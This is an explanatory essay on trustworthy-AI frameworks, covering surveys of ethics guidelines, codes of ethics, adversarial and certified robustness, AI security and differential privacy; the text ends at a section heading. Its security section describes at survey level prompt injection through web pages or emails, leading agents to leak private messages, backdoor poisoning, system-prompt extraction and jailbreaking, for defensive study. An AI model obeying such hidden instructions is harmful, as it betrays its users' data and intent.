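By 2022 there were more than 600 policy recommendations, guidelines and strategy reports on AI, according to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Several groups of researchers have surveyed samples of them to see how much they agree.

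Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched in five languages until April 2019 and found 84 documents. They labeled passages in these documents and grouped the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles under 11 principles. Five of the principles appeared in more than half of the documents. The table shows how much the demands under each of these five can differ.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | One demand | A different demand |
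|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publish the source code | Tell people where AI is in use |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Reduce bias in the data | Let people appeal against decisions |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Protect systems from hackers | Avoid a loss of human skills |
| Responsibility | 60 | Settle legal liability in advance | Encourage whistleblowing |
| Privacy | 47 | Collect less data | Pass new laws |

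The other six were beneficence (41 documents), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). No principle appeared in all 84 documents.

These counts depend heavily on how broadly each category is defined. Jobin and colleagues placed bias, diversity, accessibility, redress and the distribution of benefits all under "justice and fairness". A company that promises to check its data for bias and a campaign group that wants a right of appeal therefore count as supporting the same principle, although they want different things. The researchers themselves concluded that the documents diverged on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to implement them.

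Some of the disagreements follow the interests of the organisations involved. Companies mostly proposed technical solutions to achieve transparency, while data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits. Companies also referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. Some demands conflict. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data.

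In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld and colleagues sorted the contents of a smaller set of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. These overlap with Jobin's five but also include human control of technology and professional responsibility. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, whereas Jobin found no universal principle. This difference shows how much a finding of consensus depends on the choice of documents and categories.

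*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covers 200 documents, more than twice as many as Jobin's survey. It also examines more closely who produced them, and notes that most describe practice only in general terms and are not legally binding. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers acknowledge that they could not cover every relevant language and that they left out academic papers.

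The surveys are therefore good evidence that organisations worry about similar subjects, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the same test of a system. Organisations can use the same word without agreeing on what it means, but a test requires them to choose one meaning.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that the principles are unlikely to work in AI as they have in medicine, even if they came from there. He argues that AI development lacks four things that help doctors put principles into practice.

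Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty, a legal or professional obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their companies' main duties are to shareholders, and the person a system affects may not even be a customer. For example, a loan applicant wants credit, while the lender that bought the model wants to avoid bad debts.

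Mittelstadt anticipates the reply that hospitals have budgets and that private companies develop many new treatments. He answers that strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients to profit. This answer is reasonable but changes the argument somewhat, because a drug company's aims may be no nobler than a software company's. In such cases, regulation protects patients more than any shared aim does.

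Medicine has had centuries to develop an account of what a good doctor does, and has revised it after scandals. Software engineering has codes too, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical, with little specific advice. This gap could narrow with time, since medicine's own rules on research mostly date from the twentieth century. Other differences may last longer. AI developers come from many disciplines and work on everything from insurance to sentencing. They rarely meet the people their systems harm, and Mittelstadt cites evidence that people behave less ethically when their potential victims are distant.

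Medicine has proven methods for translating principles into practice. Doctors rarely refer explicitly to high-level principles when they make decisions. Hospital policies, ethics committees and precedents from similar cases give them more specific guidance. AI developers have methods for bringing values into design, but researchers have studied these mostly in universities, where there is less commercial pressure. The methods also tend to organise discussions about values, and give little indication of how far the finished product reflects those values.

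Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements derived from it. Each step from the principle to a requirement needs its own justification, because it involves a new choice of values. This seems to me the part of his argument that matters most for trustworthiness frameworks.

Two people could sign the same statement in favour of fairness and still disagree about whether the loan model is fair. Suppose the lender could predict repayment perfectly and approved exactly the 720 applicants who would repay. It would approve 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. Someone who thinks fairness means giving every good payer the same chance would be satisfied, but someone who thinks it means equal approval rates would not. To equalise the rates with the same number of loans, the lender would have to approve 72 per cent of each group. It would then turn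 away at least 48 people in group A who would have repaid, and lend to at least 48 in group B who would not.

**Legal and professional accountability.** A doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise, and patients can sue for malpractice. The main professional bodies in computing can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working in most countries because no licence is required. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that without a defined profession, it is unclear who the standards could be imposed on.

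This part of the comparison has aged the most, because Mittelstadt wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act. The Act places legal duties on companies and other organisations, which is one answer to the question of whom to hold to a standard. Mittelstadt also suspected that companies use voluntary principles to delay regulation. In the EU, legislators drew on earlier ethics guidelines, so the principles did not prevent a law. He wrote that the principles-based approach could count as successful if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system uses. The AI Act meets this condition only in part, since it does not generally oblige a company to put those people's interests before its own.

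His proposals follow from the comparison. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as facial recognition for the police, and wants more case studies of commercial systems, which could supply precedents like those doctors have. He also wants ethics to cover business models as well as individual developers, because an engineer with good principles may have little say over what the company sells.

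Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine supports the conclusion that principles need institutions around them. He does not claim that principles are useless or that medicine has applied them perfectly. He cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

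### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether principles guide software developers' decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is one of the largest professional bodies in computing, and it intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

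The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. They asked each participant to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, many of which came from real dilemmas that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

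The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for either students or professionals. To check whether the students had ignored the code, the researchers repeated the analysis without those who had barely looked at it. This excluded only two students, and the result stayed the same.

This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. In a scenario about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71 per cent) chose the same option, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not (50 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of scenarios. In other scenarios, the code could have improved little because almost everyone chose the better option without it. When the choice was between taking source code home on a personal drive and staying late at work, 27 of the 29 students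 who saw the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who did not.

The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. It measured what people said they would do, with no manager or deadline to influence them. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, and several were more favourable to codes.

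Another result suggests that real cases might work better. One scenario resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal was willing to write such software, and those who did not mention it were significantly more willing (p = 0.013). The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the finding fits Mittelstadt's view that people learn what a principle requires from particular cases. A framework that included the story of a biased recruiting tool might guide a developer better than one that only required fairness.

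### Is trustworthiness the right aim?

Some critics object to the aim of these frameworks as well as to their principles. One objection is that machines cannot be trustworthy in the way people can, but it is much weaker if the term also covers those responsible for the machine. Making trust a goal may still be unwise. Many of the documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed, especially those from companies, treated public trust as something to build. A smaller number warned that trust could reduce scrutiny of the companies that make AI.

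Good regulation does not necessarily produce trust either. Toreini and colleagues describe a five-degree scale of trust from organisational research. The lowest degree is "deterrence-based trust", where one party relies on another because rules leave the other little room to do harm. The researchers who devised the scale regard this as a form of distrust. By that standard, a loan applicant who relies on a lender only because the law is strict has good reason to rely on it but does not trust it.

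Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that EU legislators conflated an AI system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks. In their view, this oversimplifies trust and leaves it uncertain whether the law can bring people's trust in AI systems into line with how trustworthy those systems are.

Acceptable risk and trustworthiness differ because the people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it. A regulator might accept a loan model that refuses some applicants who would repay, because it still makes credit cheaper overall. That could be a sensible decision, but it gives those applicants no particular reason to rely on the model. Like the engineers' definition of dependability, the idea of acceptable risk leaves open who decides what is acceptable. Acceptable risk is probably necessary for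 trustworthiness, since no system is free of risk. It is not sufficient unless the people affected have some say in what counts as acceptable, or at least some means of redress.

### What principles can still do

The evidence against principles mostly concerns their use as instructions, and they may be more useful for other purposes. Mittelstadt grants that they help focus public debate on a common set of issues. A company that has publicly committed itself to fairness has to answer questions about fairness, even if it can still argue about what the word means. But the common set can also omit issues. Only 14 of the 84 documents Jobin reviewed mentioned sustainability, although training and running AI models takes a great deal of energy.

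Principles also let people criticise the tests. If "fair" meant only that a model had passed a particular bias test, nobody could coherently object that a model had passed and was still unfair. People can make this objection because the principle is vague enough to cover more than any test does, though the same vagueness makes principles poor instructions and lets a company choose the most convenient interpretation.

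Finally, principles can stay the same while the tests change. Floridi and Cowls describe their five principles as an "architecture" within which others can develop laws, technical standards and good practice for particular sectors. A test of resistance to altered images may be of little use for a chatbot, but the principle of preventing harm applies to chatbots and image-recognition systems alike. Principles change too, as medicine's growing respect for autonomy shows, but usually more slowly than technology.

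The principles' authority depends partly on who wrote them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that such principles are best understood as the outcome of fair deliberation across society. Few existing lists were produced that way. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 of the 84 documents in Jobin's review, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) also identifies the relative homogeneity of the documents' creators as a possible problem. People who had no part in writing a principle may still agree with it, but they have good reason to ask for a say in how others interpret it.

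## How are robustness, safety and security defined and measured?

Robustness is about whether a system keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Safety is about harm to people, property or the environment, whatever causes it. Security is about deliberate attackers. Robustness and security therefore depend on the cause of the trouble and safety on its consequences, so a single event can be a failure of all three. The loan model could fail in any of these ways:

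- Robustness alone: a large employer changes the layout of its payslips, and the software misreads the income of everyone who works there. A clerk notices before any decision goes out.
- Safety alone: the model correctly predicts that a borrower will repay, and she does so by selling her home.
- Security alone: a competitor submits thousands of invented applications and uses the scores to build a copy of the model. Real applicants still get the right decisions.
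- All three: a broker discovers that rewording a job title turns some refusals into approvals, and sells the trick to people who can't afford the loans. Several of them lose their savings.

Researchers don't always use the words this way. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) pairs robustness with accuracy and security with privacy, and treats safety as underpinning all its requirements. NIST's risk management framework treats robustness as much the same as generalisability, but NIST's guide to attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the word for the ability to withstand attackers.

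### Robustness to ordinary change

Natural corruption damages individual inputs without an attacker, as when fog blurs a road sign or a bad scan turns an income of £30,000 into £80,000. Testers can add blur or noise at several strengths to inputs with known answers and record the accuracy at each strength.

In distribution shift, each input may be valid, but the inputs as a whole no longer resemble the training data. The lender might open a branch in a university town and get many applicants with short credit histories. It can detect this by comparing new applications with old ones. A recession is harder to detect, because applications may look the same as before while people with the same income and history default more often. The lender learns this only when borrowers miss payments, and only about the people it approved.

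A common test is to train a model on older data and measure its accuracy on data from the most recent year. This shows how well the model would have performed during a shift that has already happened, but the next shift may be different. Some researchers hope that causal models, which represent why people default, will remain more accurate than models of correlations.

### Accuracy under attack

Random corruption is a poor test of how a model copes with adversarial (deliberately altered) inputs, because an attacker looks for the one change that works. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out the approach that became standard, which starts by specifying exactly which changes the attacker may make. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the resulting measure as an expected worst-case loss:

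worst-case loss = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

x is an input, y is the right answer, and θ is the set of numbers in the model that training adjusts. L is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. Δ is the set of allowed changes to the input. For each input, the formula finds the largest loss that any allowed change δ can produce, and E averages these losses over all the inputs the model might receive. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly finds the most damaging changes and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on them.

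For the loan model, the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and Δ contains every change of up to £500 in stated income. Suppose the model is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants, but a change within this limit would flip its decision on 60 of those 900. Its ordinary accuracy, or clean accuracy, is 90 per cent. Its worst-case loss is 0.16, and its accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, is 84 per cent.

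Calculating robust accuracy exactly is usually impractical. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that the problem is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Testers instead run the best attacks they have and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) lists several studies in which stronger attacks broke defences that had seemed to work.

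The figure also depends on Δ. Most research on images limits how far the attacker can change the pixels, which makes models easy to compare but can exclude changes as simple as rotating the picture. Tsipras and colleagues, like Wing, think the right choice depends on the application. *From technical to policy solutions*, a report for the European Commission's research centre (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez Martin, 2020), also calls for ways of assessing robustness that fit the context of use. The lender would have to ask which entries on the form people can easily misstate, and by how much. It would also have to exclude changes that ought to alter the decision, such as the loss of a job.

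### A certified guarantee

Certified methods give a lower limit on robust accuracy. They prove that no change to a particular input within a stated distance can alter the model's answer, so the guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cohen and colleagues proved this guarantee for randomised smoothing, one of these methods.

The method builds a new classifier around an existing one. Given an image, it makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and asks the original classifier to name them all. The most frequent answer becomes the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier. The answer is safe from any change smaller than the radius

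R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most frequent answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the original classifier labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies "stop sign" and the other 10 per cent "speed limit". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The difference is 2.56, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.64.

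The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. At worst, a change of 0.3 reduces the vote for "stop sign" from 90 to about 75 per cent. A change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50 per cent, so the guarantee covers only changes smaller than that.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one value by about 163 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 each. A sticker that changed 1,000 values by 100 levels would be at a distance of about 12, far outside the guarantee. Many rotations would also fall far outside it, even though a person would still recognise the sign.

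The certificate has other limits:

- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that it is right. A classifier can be certifiably wrong.
- It holds with high probability, because nobody can calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying a radius that was too large.
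- The smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker may be able to force it to abstain often.
- It covers altered inputs only, and gives no protection against false training data, theft of the model or a change in the population.

In 2019, the method certified the correct answer for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and for 12 per cent at a radius of 3. Researchers have since improved the method by cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators, with state-of-the-art results in this role. The mathematics still doesn't transfer directly to a loan form or a sentence, because bell-curve noise can't be added to text such as a job title.

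### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that a model may have to give up some accuracy to become robust. They constructed a two-class dataset in which one feature matches the right class 95 per cent of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the class, but a classifier that averages them is right more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak feature slightly can make the average indicate the wrong class. The researchers proved that, on this dataset, any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered data has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack.

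The proof concerns invented data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) doubted that real images behave the same way. They measured how far apart images of different classes are. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, even the closest pair of training images from different classes had at least one pixel value differing by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in standard tests may change each value by only 0.031, so an altered photograph of a cat remains much closer to the original than to any dog in the collection. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are this well separated, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

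The researchers blamed the training methods for the loss of accuracy. Robustly trained networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. When they added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, this gap narrowed and accuracy improved both with and without attacks.

The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. It also assumes that the classes are separate, which is plausible for cats and dogs but not for loan applicants, since two people can submit identical forms and only one may repay.

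*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) allows classes to overlap. It compares a robust classifier with the best possible ordinary one, which still makes some mistakes. If the classifier can take any shape, robust training moves its decision boundary by only a limited distance. When the best ordinary boundary is smooth, this limit is proportional to the size of the allowed input changes, so reducing them to a hundredth reduces the limit to a hundredth. When that boundary has corners, the limit is proportional to the square root of the size, so the same reduction lowers it to a tenth.

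This is reassuring in theory, but less so for a lender in practice. The limit concerns the boundary's position, and a small shift could affect many applicants if many are close to the boundary. For a model with 12 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of 0.1, the proof for finite data would also require more than 10¹⁸ applicants, ignoring constant factors.

In practice, making a model robust still lowers its accuracy considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary models. Papers on robust models rarely make this comparison, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost. The table shows Bunzel's averages. The last column compares each robust model's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary model of the same or a closely related design.

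| Images | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Difference from ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 levels per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

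The most robust model in the first row was 93.6 per cent accurate on clean inputs and 75.3 per cent accurate under attack. The robust model did better in only two of the comparisons with a matching ordinary model, each time by less than half a percentage point.

Researchers were still working on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in 2026. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls it one of the most important flaws of adversarial training, but cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether it is inherent. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes it as hard to handle. The theory no longer supports the idea that robustness must always greatly reduce accuracy, but with current methods it usually does.

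Whether robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the lender's ordinary model has 90 per cent clean accuracy and 84 per cent under attack, and a robust version has 88 and 87 per cent. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust version makes fewer of them only when more than 40 per cent of applicants manipulate their forms, which would be a very high rate. But if lending to a fraudster costs far more than refusing an honest applicant, the robust version could be the better choice at a much lower rate of manipulation.

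### Safety: from errors to harm

Safety engineers start from hazards, or possible sources of harm, and estimate how severe and how likely the harm would be. One hazard for a self-driving car is entering a junction without stopping. The error rate of the car's image classifier is only one input to the estimate of collision risk. In an invented example, the classifier misses one stop sign in 10,000, another car is crossing one time in 20, and the emergency brake fails one time in 10. Multiplying these rates gives one collision in two million junctions.

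The multiplication is valid only if the three events are independent. Thick fog could hide both the sign and the other car from the sensors, and then the true risk would be much higher. Safety engineers therefore look for common causes of failure as well as testing each part separately.

The severity of an error depends on what people use the system for. Kowald and colleagues cite an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in 2018 after its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The same mistake in an app that sorts holiday photographs would be a minor nuisance. NIST advises organisations to address risks of serious injury or death most urgently and manage them most thoroughly. It also recommends simulation, testing in the setting where the system will work, real-time monitoring, and a way for people to shut the system down or intervene.

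A fallback is what a system does when it can't do its job safely. A car might slow down and hand control to the driver, and a loan model might send uncertain cases to a clerk. Engineers can measure how often the fallback starts when it should, how often it starts unnecessarily, and how long it takes. The fallback must also be safe, which depends on the situation. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, even though it is sensible in a car park. Similarly, if the loan model sends 150 of 1,000 applications to a clerk who has time to read 20, the other 130 won't get a proper review.

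### Security: what attackers can damage

Security engineers traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain information, while integrity and availability are also attributes of dependability. Vassilev and colleagues group attacks on AI in much the same way, with privacy in place of confidentiality. The table gives examples of their attack classes.

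| What suffers | Loan model | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Working out whether someone's record was in the training data; copying the model | Extracting training data or the developer's hidden instructions |
| Integrity | Altering a form to change its score; planting false records in the training data | Hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read |
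| Availability | Submitting inputs that use up computing time; spoiling the training data until the model is useless | Using hidden instructions to stop an assistant from doing its work |

Evasion attacks alter the input to a finished model, and poisoning attacks tamper with the training data. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Developers can also import a compromised model or dataset from a supplier, which Vassilev and colleagues class as a supply chain attack.

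Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data both as text. The user writes the hostile text in direct prompt injection, while in indirect prompt injection an attacker puts it in a document that the model reads while working for somebody else. Prompt injection matters more for agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction may give a bad answer, but an agent with access to the user's email could send private messages to the attacker.

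Vassilev and colleagues add a further class of attack for generative AI, misuse, in which someone gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, also called jailbreaking. Misuse doesn't fit the traditional scheme well, because the attacker may be a paying customer and the victim someone who has never used the system. It also links security closely to safety, since whether a chatbot can cause harm depends partly on how well it resists determined users.

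The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Testers also need to state what the attacker knows and can access, because someone with a copy of the model can search for weaknesses in private.

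Vassilev and colleagues measure security by risk, which combines the threat with the severity of the outcome. They do not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the application.

### What does NIST's 2026 proof show?

In a June 2026 news release, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails (the rules, filters and other controls that keep a model from giving forbidden answers) can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof first appeared in the manuscript *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026.

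Vassilev adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. He uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n.
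3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and output it.
4. The search program is itself much shorter than n, because writing down the number n takes only about log₂ n bits. A short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction.

No checker can therefore prove all the truths of this kind. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy.

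These four steps are not enough to establish that conclusion. The unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without computing that length. A filter that blocked everything would stop every hostile prompt but be useless. A convincing impossibility proof would have to set a condition for usefulness, such as allowing most legitimate questions to be answered, and show that no filter can meet it while stopping every attack.

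Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version is even weaker. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so once n is somewhat larger than the longest prompt, the statement in step 2 is false for every prompt. Being unable to prove a false statement is not a weakness in a checker.

The proof also assumes that the system contains information worth extracting and that its guardrails stay fixed. It doesn't show attackers how to find a successful prompt, how many such prompts exist, or how long a search would take.

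The practical advice has better support than the theorem. Vassilev points out that people can disguise a request in endless ways, such as through fiction, metaphor or a gradual change of subject. He cites a 2025 study, based on a large public competition, in which attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that organisations employ "red teams" to look for new attacks before criminals find them, update the guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The results of a language model's security test are therefore more informative if the testers report when they ran it, which attacks they tried and how much effort they spent.

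## How do privacy and transparency become technical elements?

Privacy and transparency each name both a principle and a technical element. *POLARIS* (Baldassarre, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) quotes the EU guidelines' description of privacy as "a fundamental right particularly affected by AI systems". Engineers also use the word for a measurable limit on how much a model reveals about the people in its data. Transparency is both a duty to inform people and a property of a model whose workings they can follow. In both cases the technical element covers only part of the principle. For example, a lender could do well on every privacy test and still use its customers' records for something they never agreed to.

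### Differential privacy

Deleting names from a dataset doesn't reliably protect the people in it, because an attacker may know other facts about them. Suppose a lender publishes the number of customers in a village who have missed a payment. The figure is 41 in March and 42 in April, and the only change was that one new customer joined. Anyone who knows the new customer's identity can work out that this person missed a payment.

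Differential privacy prevents this by adding randomness, so that any published result is almost as likely without a given person's record as with it. A procedure M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M might publish a statistic or train a model. D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, and a smaller value means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance, which is zero in the strictest version. For a simple count, the lender can satisfy the strictest version by adding suitable random noise that averages 1/ε in size. The published number of late payers is then wrong by 1 on average if ε is 1, and by 10 if ε is 0.1.

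Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, translate ε into an attacker's confidence. They assume an attacker who knows every other record and wants to find out whether one more person's record is in the data. If the attacker starts with a probability p that it is, the strictest version limits the final probability to

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε))

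An attacker who starts with even odds can become at most about 73 per cent confident if ε is 1, and 52.5 per cent if ε is 0.1. The table shows the formula's results for other cases.

| Attacker's confidence beforehand | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 96.1% | Over 99.99% |

*Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that someone deciding whether to release data should look at the change in an attacker's confidence more than the final level. An attacker who ends up 90.9 per cent confident has learned very little if they started at 90 per cent. Kazan and colleagues cite critics who think individuals care more about the absolute risk. A rise from 1 to 2.7 per cent nearly triples the attacker's confidence, but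 many people would mind it less than a rise from 90 to 96 per cent.

The limits in the last column are for the worst case. They look alarming because developers typically choose values of ε between 1 and 10, according to *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023). *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests that practical applications may not need such a strong guarantee. A large ε may therefore give useful protection, but the formula guarantees little of it.

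A single value of ε can also hide important choices. The values add up across releases, so ten statistics with an ε of 0.1 each can have a total ε of 1. The developer also has to decide what counts as one record. Kazan and colleagues note that some organisations apply the protection separately to each day of a user's data. Someone who uses such a service all year has much weaker protection than a reader would expect from the published ε.

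NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database, and says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. In March 2025 it published official guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues. A buyer who hears such a promise should at least ask for the privacy parameters ε and δ and the definition of a record.

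### Membership-inference tests

In a membership-inference test, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. For example, if a lender trained a model only on customers who had defaulted, knowing that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they had defaulted.

Models tend to make smaller errors on records from their training data, but some records are easy for any model. The strongest tests of whether a record was in the training data therefore use reference models. The tester trains many models similar to the target, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's errors on that record are closer to the target's.

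Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models to run such tests. The models were small by current standards, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers mainly report the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the test ranks a random record from the training data above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

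The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the researchers trained models in the usual way, with a single pass through the data. Repetition made the records easier to detect. For one model, a single pass through the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while two passes through half of it gave 0.744. These are averages, so some records may be much more exposed. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extracting training text, so a good result on one test doesn't rule out the other kind of leak.

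As with robustness, a guarantee sets an upper limit and an attack sets a lower one. Differential privacy limits what any attacker could learn, while a successful attack proves that a model leaks at least as much as the attack revealed, and a failed attack proves little. Hayes and colleagues point out that weaker attacks on language models often did no better than guessing. Some appeared to do well only because the records from outside the training data were newer, so the attacks may have detected the records' age rather than whether they were in the training data.

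### What the privacy tests leave out

Neither method can detect a lack of consent. A lender could buy its customers' shopping records without asking them, train a model on the records with an ε of 0.1, and do very well on both. The methods also can't detect what the data is used for. Customers may accept that the lender uses their repayment history to set credit limits but object if it sells the resulting model to landlords, although ε is the same either way. Differential privacy does not necessarily protect the stored records either, as NIST warns in slides on its draft guidelines, so someone who breaks into the server may still get the originals.

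Differential privacy also permits conclusions about people who are not in the data. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a study that finds smoking causes lung cancer. Its readers will then think a smoker is at higher risk, whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, a loan model may learn that self-employed plumbers often default, and give a low score to a plumber who has never dealt with the lender. Preventing this would stop the model from learning general patterns, which is usually the reason for training it. Whether the lender may use such a pattern against an individual is a question of principle.

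### The cost to small groups

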